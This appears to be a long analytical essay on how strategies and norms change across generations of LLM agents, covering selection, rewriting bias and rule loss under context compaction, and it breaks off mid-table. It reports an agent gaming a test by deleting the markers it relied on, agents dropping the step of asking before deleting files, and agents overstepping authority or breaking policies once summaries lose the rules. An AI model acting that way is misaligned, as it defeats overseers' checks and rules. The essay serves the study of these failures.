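R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

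This is the relative entropy between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's, a standard measure in information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It grows with the square of the error when behaviour is close to the best, so halving the error cuts the regret to about a quarter.

Suppose the environment changes permanently from p_old to p_new. A small share of the population already behaves optimally for p_new, and the rest still follow p_old. In a Darwinian population neither group changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the well-adapted group outgrows the rest. That group's advantage in log growth per generation equals the other group's regret, which Lo and Zhao call Δ. The badly adapted share eventually shrinks in proportion to e^(−Δt), where t is the number of generations. The population's regret depends on the square of its error, so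 it shrinks in proportion to e^(−2Δt).

In a Lamarckian population the badly adapted group also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap and passes on the result:

f′ = f + λ(p_new − f)

The gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ per generation, so regret falls at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ).

For example, let p_old be 0.5 and p_new be 0.8. Then Δ = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193, and the Darwinian rate is about 0.385. With λ = 0.3, the Lamarckian rate is about 0.713, nearly twice as high. A learning lineage goes from 0.5 to 0.59, then to 0.653, and continues towards 0.8.

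The rates leave out a delay that Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. If well-adapted individuals are rare at first, a Darwinian population has to wait while they multiply, and every thousandfold reduction in their starting share adds about 36 generations in this example. If there are none at the start, a Darwinian population never adapts, but a Lamarckian one still can because its members can learn the new behaviour. The table gives the approximate time each population needs to remove 99% of its initial regret.

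| Population | Well adapted at the start | Long-run rate | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 1 in 1,000 | 0.385 | About 50 |
| Darwinian | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.385 | About 85 |
| Lamarckian, λ = 0.1 | None | 0.211 | 24 |
| Lamarckian, λ = 0.3 | None | 0.713 | 7 |

The third row has a lower long-run rate than either Darwinian population but still reaches the target sooner, because it has no seed penalty. Learning that slow lowers the long-run rate because it makes the two groups more alike, so the better one loses the advantage that selection depends on. Lamarckian inheritance has the higher long-run rate only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.175 here.

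In Lo and Zhao's own simulation, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 is well adapted at the start, and λ is 0.1. Removing 99% of the regret takes about 145 generations under Darwinian inheritance and 22 under Lamarckian inheritance.

The model is biased towards Lamarckian inheritance in two ways. It leaves out mutation, which could supply the missing behaviour in a real Darwinian population. Learning in the model also always moves behaviour towards the best value, whereas agents often draw the wrong lesson from their experience.

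### What imperfect transmission costs

In a simple model, the fraction λ equals ℓr, where ℓ is the share of the gap that an agent closes in its lifetime and r is the share of that improvement it passes to its successor. If ℓ is 0.3, Lamarckian inheritance has the higher long-run rate in the example only if r is above about 58%.

Liu's relays give a rough idea of r. When passing on short notes, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 26% of its learning and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 48%. If those were losses per generation, λ would fall from 0.3 to 0.22 for Sol and to 0.16 for Luna, which is below break-even. Liu measured the loss over several generations in a different task, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the effect.

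Rewriting a text can also lose what earlier agents had learned, which Lo and Zhao's rule leaves out. Suppose each handoff closes 30% of the gap to 0.8 but also loses 10% of the distance already covered from 0.5. The lineage then settles at 0.725, which leaves about 8% of the initial regret. The facts in Liu's notes levelled off for the same reason. Copying a weight file loses nothing, which gives weights an advantage here, although further training can still overwrite what an earlier generation learned.

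### Adapting to the wrong target

Fast learning helps only if it moves towards the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao extend the Lamarckian model so that each agent also tries several variants of its behaviour, and an evaluator picks the best before learning continues. When the evaluator is right, more variants always mean faster adaptation. If the evaluator has the wrong target, p̃ instead of p_new, the agents approach p̃ exactly as fast as they would have approached p_new, so the evaluator's measure shows normal progress. But their true regret settles at the regret of p̃ instead of falling to zero, and more variants only make it settle there sooner.

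Selection can still correct the population, because reproduction in this model depends on actual outcomes, not on the evaluator. But the nearer the wrong target is to the right one, the longer the correction takes. If the evaluator aims at 0.7 when the best value is 0.8, well-adapted individuals gain only 0.026 per generation in log growth instead of 0.193. Starting from one in 1,000, they would need about 270 generations to make up half the population. Selection can't make this correction if the population contains no well-adapted individuals.

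Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. A norm could disappear in a similar way. If an agent is scored only on finished jobs, it will learn from experience that asking a person before deleting files wastes time, and a Lamarckian agent will pass that lesson on.

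### Learning by rewriting against learning by training

Experiments that compare written strategies with trained weights mostly compare two kinds of Lamarckian learning. In both, a system makes attempts, and the results change what the next version starts with. They differ in how much of each attempt the system can use. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model try each problem several times and then changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The only feedback it uses from each attempt is a score, which it compares with the group's average. A model that rewrites a prompt can also read the reasoning and the error messages.

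*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a prompt optimiser. GEPA runs a prompt on a few problems, then gives a model the full record and any feedback so that it can write a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same problems, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set. When choosing the next parent, GEPA favours prompts that hold the best score on at least one problem, even if their average is poor.

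Agrawal and colleagues compared this with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, giving GRPO 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
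| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts is the best case, from IFBench, and counts GEPA's attempts only until it found its final prompt. Over the full budgets, GEPA used about six times fewer attempts. GRPO may also have had too little data, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects give it up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

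Selection mattered even though the prompts came from experience. On four of the tasks, always rewriting the best prompt so far raised the average score by 6.1 points, while GEPA's more varied choice of parents raised it by 12.4. Always rewriting the best prompt also made IFBench scores worse than with no optimisation.

Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen also worked in GPT-4.1 Mini, whereas Qwen's trained weights could not have been moved into that model. The prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

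Written strategies are easy to damage, though. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions that would hurt performance, and it produced a prompt with a few true remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model answered with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

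He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, tested learning over a much shorter period. An agent played the same text adventure several times in a row, and after each game a second model read the transcript and revised the agent's prompt, memory, settings and tool routines. The score is the share of available points the agent collected over the whole series. EvoTest averaged 0.47 across six games, compared with 0.30 for GRPO and 0.23 for training the model to imitate its own moves.

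Most of that lead came from using different models. EvoTest's agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenAI's o3 as the reviser, while the weight-training methods used Qwen3-32B. He et al. also ran three of the games with Qwen3-32B in every role.

| Game | Imitating its own moves | GRPO | EvoTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Zork1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Balances | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
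| Average | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

EvoTest's remaining lead comes entirely from the game Detective, and a weight-training method scored slightly higher on each of the other games. A text revision took 20 to 30 seconds, while a weight update took five to ten minutes on four expensive processors. The conditions also put weight training at a disadvantage, because one game provides very little data for an update.

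Text's early lead doesn't mean that it performs better in the end. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), with GEPA's first author among the lead authors, write in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that optimising the context alone usually can't match the gains from updating weights. They trained prompts and weights together, then tested each separately. On difficult claim checking, the prompts alone reached 10.6%, the weights alone 11.6%, and the two together 21.2%. In mathematics, almost all of the gain, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. That fits GRPO's win on AIME, although the model in the mathematics test was also worse than usual at following instructions. The prompts and weights had adapted to each other in training, so these figures don't show what either would have achieved if trained alone.

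### When experience produces bad advice

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, separate the ability to follow a good rule from the ability to write one, which earlier comparisons had mixed together. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on text games. Short rules written by people raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the agents could follow good ones. The agents had some extra help, since people also told them which kind of game each rule was for.

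Rules that a model wrote from the agents' failures did not produce a reliable gain. With rules based on step-by-step records, success was 1.9 points lower than with the original instructions. Ray and Goyal then let the learner compare two actions taken from the same position, which should make it clearer which decision mattered, but success was still 1.3 points lower. GEPA gained 1.3 points, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 3.1 to a gain of 5.6.

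Ray and Goyal also read 32 of the learned rules. Only seven were sound strategies that an agent could carry out. Nine were too general to help, and the other sixteen were shortcuts, wrong or garbled. In Lo and Zhao's terms, λ was close to zero for these agents, because passing on a lesson helps only if the lesson is right. The result may not hold for stronger models, and Ray and Goyal did not test whether weight training would have done better on the same games.

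Learning through text also shares some faults with learning through weights. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) describes advice that swings back and forth because a model rewrites it after each unusual failure, and fixes for rare cases that overwrite a strategy that used to work. The paper's remedies, such as drawing lessons from a batch of attempts instead of one and returning to old failures, come from ordinary machine learning.

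### When inherited learning hurts

Even a correct lesson can harm a successor whose circumstances are different. Some studies of simulated evolution found that Lamarckian inheritance loses its advantage when the environment changes quickly, while recent work with robots found that it still helps. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots over 100 generations, and each robot learned to control its body during its life. In the Lamarckian version, offspring started from the best control settings their parent had learned. In the Darwinian version, they started from a mutated copy of the settings their parent was born with, so learning could still help through the Baldwin effect.

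On rough ground that changed every generation, the Lamarckian robots did better however much the ground changed, because a good way of walking over one set of bumps also works on another. De Bruin and colleagues then used flat ground and reversed the direction of travel every generation. The Darwinian robots now did better, because the Lamarckian ones inherited a skill for going the wrong way. When each robot was given an extra input that indicated the right direction, the Lamarckian robots did better again, and those that learned by reinforcement went from the worst of the four groups to the best. Lamarckian inheritance therefore hurt only when the changes required opposite behaviour and the robots couldn't tell which one to use.

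In a variant of Lo and Zhao's example, better learning makes this worse. The best value of f switches between 0.8 and 0.2 every generation, and each generation acts on what its parent learned. A lineage that stays at 0.5 has a regret of 0.19. One that learns with λ = 0.3 is always slightly on the wrong side of 0.5, and its regret is 0.26. With λ = 0.9, it arrives at almost exactly the wrong behaviour each time, and its regret is 0.65.

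Niranjani and colleagues tested an evolved rule to put everything into a shared pool, and it failed in much the same way once the pool lost value. A rule to contribute only while the pool grows would have suited both conditions, if the agents could tell which one they were in. An agent's context can supply that signal, but it helps only if the inherited text or training leads the agent to use it.

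Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, question how experimenters measure the benefit. In their simulation, creatures on a grid learn when to rest, feed or divide, and offspring can inherit part of what their parent learned. To test whether the learning itself helps, the researchers compared it with random changes of the same size. With 512 inherited changes allowed, populations that inherited learning filled the grid in all 20 runs, while those with fully random changes filled it in at most two.

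That comparison was unfair because about a quarter of the random change, measured by squared size, affected situations that no creature could meet. When Wu and colleagues randomised only the preferred action and kept each change in the situation where learning had occurred, 18 of 20 runs succeeded. Inherited learning was still faster, taking 2,290 time steps on average, compared with 7,160 for the randomised changes.

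Stopping inheritance early could reverse the result. In one setting with a limit of 1,024 inherited changes, the randomised populations filled the grid in all 20 runs, while the learning populations did so in five. After reaching the limit, creatures still learned during their lives but passed no new lessons to their offspring. A follow-up with smaller changes suggests that the limit hurt the learning populations because they bred so quickly. They reached it after about 134 time steps, compared with 724 for the randomised populations, so they were probably left with the lessons of their first few generations. Freezing a set of agent notes after a fixed number of edits could cause the same problem.

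Inheritance also matters less when successors learn quickly. When Wu and colleagues erased newborns' inherited preferences, the number of successful runs fell from 20 to six. When newborns learned four times as fast, all 20 runs succeeded even with the preferences erased, though they took 1,610 time steps instead of 1,210.

Inherited weights can also make later learning harder. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then trained it on claim checking. Its accuracy on the new task fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step test, while the original model learned the task normally. The damage depended on the first task, since a model trained on physics questions could still learn claim checking.

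## Do inherited texts change by selection, by chance or by the model's own bias?

A population's strategies can become more generous over ten generations through selection, through the model's bias when it rewrites them, or through drift, where chance determines which agents leave successors. The cause affects how long a norm is likely to last. A norm that spread by selection should persist as long as it benefits the agents that follow it, but one that came from the model's bias may disappear when an operator switches to another model.

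### The Price equation

The equation that Henrich and Boyd used to separate selection from the changes learners make comes from George Price, who worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory. It works the same way for agents. Let z be a trait of an agent, such as the share it gives away, and let w be the number of successors it leaves (not the weights of a network). The average of the trait then changes from one generation to the next by

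Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of successors and Δz is the difference between an agent and its successors. The first term measures selection, and the second includes rewriting bias.

The equation follows from the definitions. The new average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, because each parent counts once for every successor. Subtracting the old average z̄ leaves the two terms above. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the equation makes no predictions by itself.

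Suppose four agents leave four successors, and the model that rewrites their strategies lowers generosity by five points each time.

| Agent | Share it gives | Successors | Share each successor gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | – |
| B | 40% | 1 | 35% |
| C | 50% | 1 | 45% |
| D | 70% | 2 | 65% |

The average rises from 45% to 52.5%. Selection contributes +12.5 points and rewriting −5.

The covariance would still be 12.5 points if a lottery had decided which agents left successors and happened to give the same result. Gardner removes luck by replacing each agent's actual number of successors with its expected number. In a fair lottery, the expected number is one for each of the four agents, so the selection term is zero and the 12.5 points are drift. Expected numbers can't be observed in a single run, so an experimenter has to repeat the run and see whether the average moves the same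 way each time.

Biologists can usually treat a steady trend in a trait as a sign of selection, because copying DNA adds no systematic change and so the second term is close to zero. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows why this inference fails for culture. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner copying five singers from the generation before. Songs became simpler along almost identical curves in three scenarios. In the first, selection caused the trend, because learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, selection played no part, because learners chose singers at random, but they forgot details. In the third, selection opposed the trend, because learners preferred singers with complex songs, but they forgot so much that songs still became simpler. A rise in donations in a population of agents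 could likewise have any of these three explanations.

### Two markets and a control

Pilgrim and colleagues separated selection from rewriting bias in an October 2026 experiment, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each run, 20 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds, typically one like (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, and successors inherited only those prompts. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid.

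Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. The program removed agents whose balance fell below zero. To replace each one, it randomly picked a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite it "with variation". The instruction did not mention money, so Claude could not tailor the rewrite to what the market rewarded. In a control condition without payments, the program removed two random agents every round and replaced them with rewrites of randomly chosen prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

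At first, agents lost units at about the same rate in both markets. An agent that answered 37% of problems correctly lost 215 units per round on average in the accuracy market, and one that used 309 tokens lost 209 in the token market, so either could last about five rounds. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the accuracy market, or had to use 100 tokens or fewer in the token market.

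| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Agents in the token market became nearly useless at arithmetic, although the market never rewarded wrong answers. Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was similar in each condition, so it comes from the model and not from the market. Claude gets more of these problems right when it writes out its working. Prompts in the accuracy market came to include lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "Silence is mandatory". In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and accuracy, Cov(w, z), can be strongly negative even if fitness depends only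 on tokens.

A company that keeps its cheapest agents might likewise select against those that ask a person before deleting files, because asking takes tokens. The experiment tested only arithmetic, but in most deployed systems tokens cost money.

### Could it be chance?

Population genetics gives a forecast of what chance alone would do. In the Moran model, a random individual dies and a copy of another random individual replaces it. Take the N agents alive at the end and trace their ancestors backwards. While there are k separate lineages, each replacement merges two of them with probability

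k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

This is the chance that the replaced agent belonged to one of the k lineages, k/N, multiplied by the chance that its parent belonged to another, (k − 1)/(N − 1). It follows from the merging rate that Berestycki (2009), in *Recent progress in coalescent theory*, derives for the model. Treating the decline as smooth, after t replacements

(k − 1)/k = ((N − 1)/N) e^(−t/(N(N − 1)))

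The control had 20 agents and about 50 replacements, so the right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.877 = 0.833 and k is about 6. The table compares such forecasts with the average number of founders that still had descendants at the end.

| Condition | Replacements | Founders left if only chance acts | Founders left in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Token market | 50 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
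| Accuracy market | 19 | 10.5 | 5.1 |

The control kept slightly more founders than forecast, but over ten runs the difference could be chance. The token market had almost the same turnover as the control but kept far fewer founders, and in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from one founder. Drift would need about 360 replacements on average to reach a single founder, or 180 rounds at two replacements per round. These results point to selection. The accuracy market also kept only half as many founders as expected by chance, which is easy to miss in a direct comparison with the control because the accuracy market had much less turnover.

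These counts are suggestive but not conclusive. The forecast assumes that every agent is equally likely to go bankrupt next, but a newcomer in either market had 1,000 units to spend before it could go bankrupt. The founders therefore tended to go bankrupt at around the same time, and at most five parents supplied the replacements in any round. Replacing many agents at once from so few parents would eliminate founders faster than forecast, even if the prompts made no difference.

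The direction of change is better evidence against drift. Token use fell in all ten runs of the token market and rose in all ten runs of the accuracy market. Drift would have raised token use in some runs of each market and lowered it in others.

### What the control can rule out

Rewriting bias could also push ten runs in the same direction. In the control, which had no selection, token use and accuracy tended to rise, so rewriting bias can't explain why both fell in the token market, where selection overcame any bias there was.

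The accuracy market is harder to interpret because accuracy also rose in the control, by 29 points compared with 57 in the market. Rewriting alone may therefore account for as much as half of the gain. The control's rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for their twelve tests (p = 0.117), but ten runs are too few to rule out bias. The market still ended significantly more accurate than the control, at 94% against 67%, but its token use did not differ significantly from the control's. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four market changes to selection, but not the accuracy market's rise in token use.

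Subtracting the control's change from a market's would not reliably isolate the effect of selection either, because rewriting bias may depend on the text. Claude might make a plain prompt more elaborate but make "You are a silent calculator" even terser, and the control populations had few such prompts to rewrite. The control also had nearly three times as many rewrites as the accuracy market, which gave any bias more chances to accumulate. A more direct method would compare each new prompt with its parent within each condition, which gives Δz itself. This should be possible because Pilgrim and colleagues recorded which prompt each agent inherited and published their data.

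### Which way do models rewrite?

Chains of rewriting show the model's bias without selection. Each text in a chain has exactly one successor, so w is the same for all of them, the covariance is zero, and any systematic change must come from transmission.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, all now outdated, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. They started from 20 texts by people and told the models to rephrase each text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. At every step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. To find out where a property was heading, they fitted a line to its values at the start and end of the chains:

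final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the same value from any starting point. This value, I/(1 − s), is the attractor, and its strength is 1 − s. For example, suppose texts with a positivity of −0.8 end at 0 and texts at 0.8 stay at 0.8. Then s is 0.5, I is 0.4, and the attractor is at 0.8 with a strength of 0.5.

Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Looser instructions moved texts more strongly toward attractors, with the strongest effect when models continued a text and the weakest when they rephrased it. In the donor game, newcomers were told to modify the advice they read and create their own strategy. That is closer to taking inspiration from a text than to rephrasing it, so the model's own tendencies should strongly influence inherited strategies.

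Fitting a line can identify only one attractor, but there may be more. With both Llama models, the positivity of the texts ended up in two clusters. If these are two attractors, Henrich and Boyd's argument could apply, because selection could favor one over the other. In the theory of iterated learning, chains converge to the learners' prior beliefs. Perez and colleagues instead define attractors as fixed points, because they do not want to assume that models have priors as people do.

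*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly paraphrases or translates a text, the successive versions can fall into a cycle or keep diverging instead of settling on one version, depending on the model and the text.

More recent models also change how certain a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. One report said that lung disease might explain extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase said that it did. Most of the models raised the certainty of a claim 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced on scientific findings, and Llama lowered the certainty of the radiology sentences more often than it raised it. Another model judged which text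 sounded more certain, and it agreed more closely with the average human judgment than a typical human judge did.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Larger models also changed certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 27% of medical sentences in a single paraphrase.

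The same tendency could turn an agent's guess into a rule, though Belem and colleagues did not study agents' notes. After a few generations, "strangers who refuse may be selfish" could become "strangers who refuse are selfish", and agents would then punish justified refusals. The effect could be helpful for a safety rule, if "you should probably ask first" became "ask first".

Telling the models to preserve certainty removed most of the directional bias. They then raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, but still changed it in around 40% of rewrites. In the Price equation, this instruction brings the average of Δz close to zero, while individual texts still change a lot. A population might therefore keep the right average while many of its agents have the wrong rule.

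Asking for small edits may not help much either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared people's revisions of their own essays with revisions by GPT-5-mini. The model shifted the essays' meaning in one common direction, even when told to make minimal edits, while people changed their essays less and in varied directions.

A shared direction also reduces the variation that selection needs. Gardner notes that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against it, so if all agents are alike, the term is zero. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this loss of variety in short programs that steer an agent around a grid. A model mutated each program 300 times in a row without selection. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of mutations repeated an earlier structure,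 which leaves at most about 20 new structures in 300 attempts. Most of the remaining variation was in details such as turning left instead of right. The traditional method, which replaces random parts of a program with random code, did not converge in this way. Norms are very different from short programs, so written strategies may not converge as strongly.

### How accurate must copying be?

Selection can preserve a norm against copying errors only if the norm pays well enough. In 1971, Manfred Eigen found a limit to how much error selection can overcome, now called the error threshold. Suppose agents with a norm leave σ successors for every one that other agents leave, and a successor inherits the norm intact with probability Q. If agents without the norm never regain it, the share x that has it changes to

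x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x)

When the norm is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and the share grows only if

σQ > 1

Above this threshold the share settles at (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1), and below it the norm disappears. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* gives the same condition for molecules that copy themselves.

| Norm copied intact (Q) | Smallest advantage needed | Share with the norm at a 20% advantage | Share at a 50% advantage |
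|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 94% | 97% |
| 95% | 5% | 70% | 85% |
| 89% | 12% | 34% | 67% |
| 80% | 25% | None | 40% |

The 89% row uses the rate at which facts survived from note to note in Liu's relays. At that rate, a norm that gives its followers a 10% advantage would still die out, but the agents would carry on without it. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) stress in *Quasispecies Made Simple* that crossing an error threshold replaces one type with another and need not shrink the population. An operator who only watches whether agents finish their jobs might therefore not notice that the norm had disappeared.

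A norm that is easy to copy can also displace a better one. In the model of Bull and colleagues, a type's success depends on how many intact copies it leaves, which is its fitness multiplied by the share of its successors without errors. A detailed donation formula with a 20% fitness advantage that survives 80% of rewrites scores 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. A vague rule such as "be generous to generous people" has a fitness of only 1, but if it survives every paraphrase, it scores 1 and displaces the formula.

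Many safety rules put the agents that follow them at a disadvantage, which makes σ less than 1. Such a rule dies out even if it is copied perfectly, because σQ is still below 1 when Q is 100%. To keep the rule, someone has to change the payoffs, for example by removing agents that break it, or exempt the rule from competition by pasting it into every agent's prompt.

The threshold also assumes that a lost norm never returns. Bull and colleagues show that there is no strict threshold if even a few successors regain what their parents lost. Suppose agents that follow a rule leave 10% fewer successors, and the rule survives 89% of rewrites. If 1% of the successors of agents without the rule regain it, about 5% of the population will have the rule in the long run. If 14% regain it, about 48% will. The model's bias in rewriting could restore lost rules in this way. A model trained to be cautious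 might add "ask before deleting" to a strategy that lacked it, and the rule would then last because of the model's weights, whatever happened to the inherited text.

Chance also affects which norms survive in small populations. With 12 or 20 agents, a norm above the threshold can still disappear in a few unlucky generations, and the loss is permanent unless something restores it.

### Are Claude's rewrites generous?

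Vallinder and Hughes did not test their suggestion that rewriting bias helped to make Claude's populations generous and GPT-4o's stingy. The bias would not have to be very large. Half of each new generation were survivors who kept their strategies, so rewriting could change only the newcomers' strategies. For rewriting alone to produce the 4.35% rise per generation in the best Claude run, newcomers would have to give about 8.7% more than the survivors whose advice they read. For GPT-4o's fall of 1.65% per generation, they would have to give about 3.3% less.

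Comparing the donations recorded in the game is not enough, because most strategies respond to what other agents give. A survivor that matches its partners' generosity will give more once the population becomes more generous, although its text has not changed. The fixed background population that Vallinder and Hughes propose would solve this problem, and the experiment could go like this:

1. Collect sets of six parent strategies, from very stingy to very generous, and use the same sets for every model.
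2. Have each model write a few hundred new strategies from each set, with the donor game's original instruction.
3. Put each parent and each newcomer, one at a time, into a group of eleven agents that follow fixed scripts, and record how much it gives.
4. Subtract the parents' average from each newcomer's donation to get Δz.

If Claude's newcomers gave more than their parents and GPT-4o's gave less, that would suggest that the models have different biases but would not prove it. Newcomers in the donor game knew the rules and saw the survivors' scores, so Claude might have worked out that giving more leads to higher scores. Repeating the test with the scores shuffled would show whether newcomers were responding to them, and hiding the payoffs as well would leave newcomers little basis for working out which strategy is best. Having Claude play the strategies that GPT-4o wrote, and GPT-4o play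 Claude's, would show how much of the generosity comes from the strategies a model writes and how much from the way it interprets them.

The experimenter should also vary the parents' generosity, because Claude might raise donations when the parents give 40% and lower them when they give 80%. The donation level at which Δz crosses zero would be the attractor, and would predict where a Claude population settles without selection. Each model should also rewrite its own output for several generations, because a single rewrite can be misleading. When Perez and colleagues told models to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine.

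## Are norms lost when the text that holds them is summarised?

When a model summarises a long record, it often leaves out the rules, and an agent working from the summary may then do something the rules forbade. The evidence comes from compaction, in which software replaces most of an agent's context with a short summary so that the agent can keep working. Compaction is the closest measured counterpart to inheriting a rewritten norm, because the agent that continues has the same weights but only the summary to work from. However, most of the studies follow one agent through a single session, so they measure one or a few successive rewrites rather than generations of agents under selection.

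### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Compaction* documents one widely used form of summarisation, in which the software has Claude summarise the conversation once its token count passes a set threshold.

Some programs keep the system prompt whole and summarise only what came after it. A rule can still be lost if it arrived later, in a user's message, a memory file or a policy document that the agent read.

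### What agents do once a rule has gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks over 1,323 episodes. In one task, a company policy forbids emailing anyone outside the company. The agent works on other things until the software compacts its context, and then a user asks it to email a contract draft to an outside lawyer. A program checks the recipient's address, so the grading needs no judgement.

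No model broke a rule that was still visible in full. After one compaction, models broke the rules in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when no rule had been stated. Compaction therefore removed nearly two thirds of the rules' effect. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rules more often after compaction (59%) than with no rule (37%), and Chen suggests that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it. Each of the DeepSeek-V4 figures comes from only 27 episodes, so the difference could be chance.

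Another model then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% where the summary kept the rule and 38% where it dropped it. Those figures include runs from other parts of the study, but a second check of 81 ordinary compactions gave almost the same result, 0% and 40%. Chen also ruled out context length as the cause, at least for GLM-5.1. That model never broke the rule when it was visible in a long, uncompressed context, broke it in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it, and stopped when Chen put the rule back.

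Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, deliberately removed rules from summaries, so their experiment measures the effect of losing a rule but not how often summaries lose one. In one task, an agent may prepare to roll back a faulty software release but must wait for the release owner's approval before doing it. Five models each worked on four such tasks. They overstepped their authority in 0% of runs with either the full history or a summary that kept the rules, and in 87% of runs with a summary that left them out. The researchers had picked tasks that produced many violations. Across a wider set of ten tasks, the rate with the rules left out was 62%.

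### Written rules and trained norms

Five of Chen's nine tasks involve company policies that a model has no reason to follow unless somebody states them. The other four involve safety norms that models often refuse to break anyway because of their training.

| Rule | Kind | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company policy | 67% |
| Email nobody outside the company | Company policy | 62% |
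| Send status reports through the set channel | Company policy | 43% |
| Spend no more than $100 | Company policy | 43% |
| Run database operations only in the approved region | Company policy | 33% |
| Do not destroy production data | Safety norm | 14% |
| Do not read secret access keys | Safety norm | 10% |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0% |
| Do not switch off audit logging | Safety norm | 0% |

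Compaction raised violations by an average of 50 points for the company policies and 6 points for the safety norms. The summary could drop either kind of rule, but the models in effect had a second copy of the safety norms in their weights.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that trained norms survive a rewrite better than written ones, but the comparison is flawed because the two groups contain different rules, and destroying a database is far more serious than writing an email in Spanish. A better test would put a rule in one model's context and train the same rule into another model. The result is also little help to a company with its own policies, since no developer trains a model on a single customer's rules, such as a spending limit.

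### The model that writes the summary

Chen then had three models act on one another's summaries, using only the company policies. The table gives the share of runs in which the acting model broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
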